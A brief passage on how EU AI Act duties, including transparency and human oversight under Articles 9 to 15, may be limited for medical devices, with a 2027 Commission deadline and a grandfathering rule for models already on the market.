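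The duties for medical devices may still change before 2028. The July regulation allows the Commission to limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include transparency and human oversight, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that manufacturers will still have to deal with both sets of rules.

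If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.
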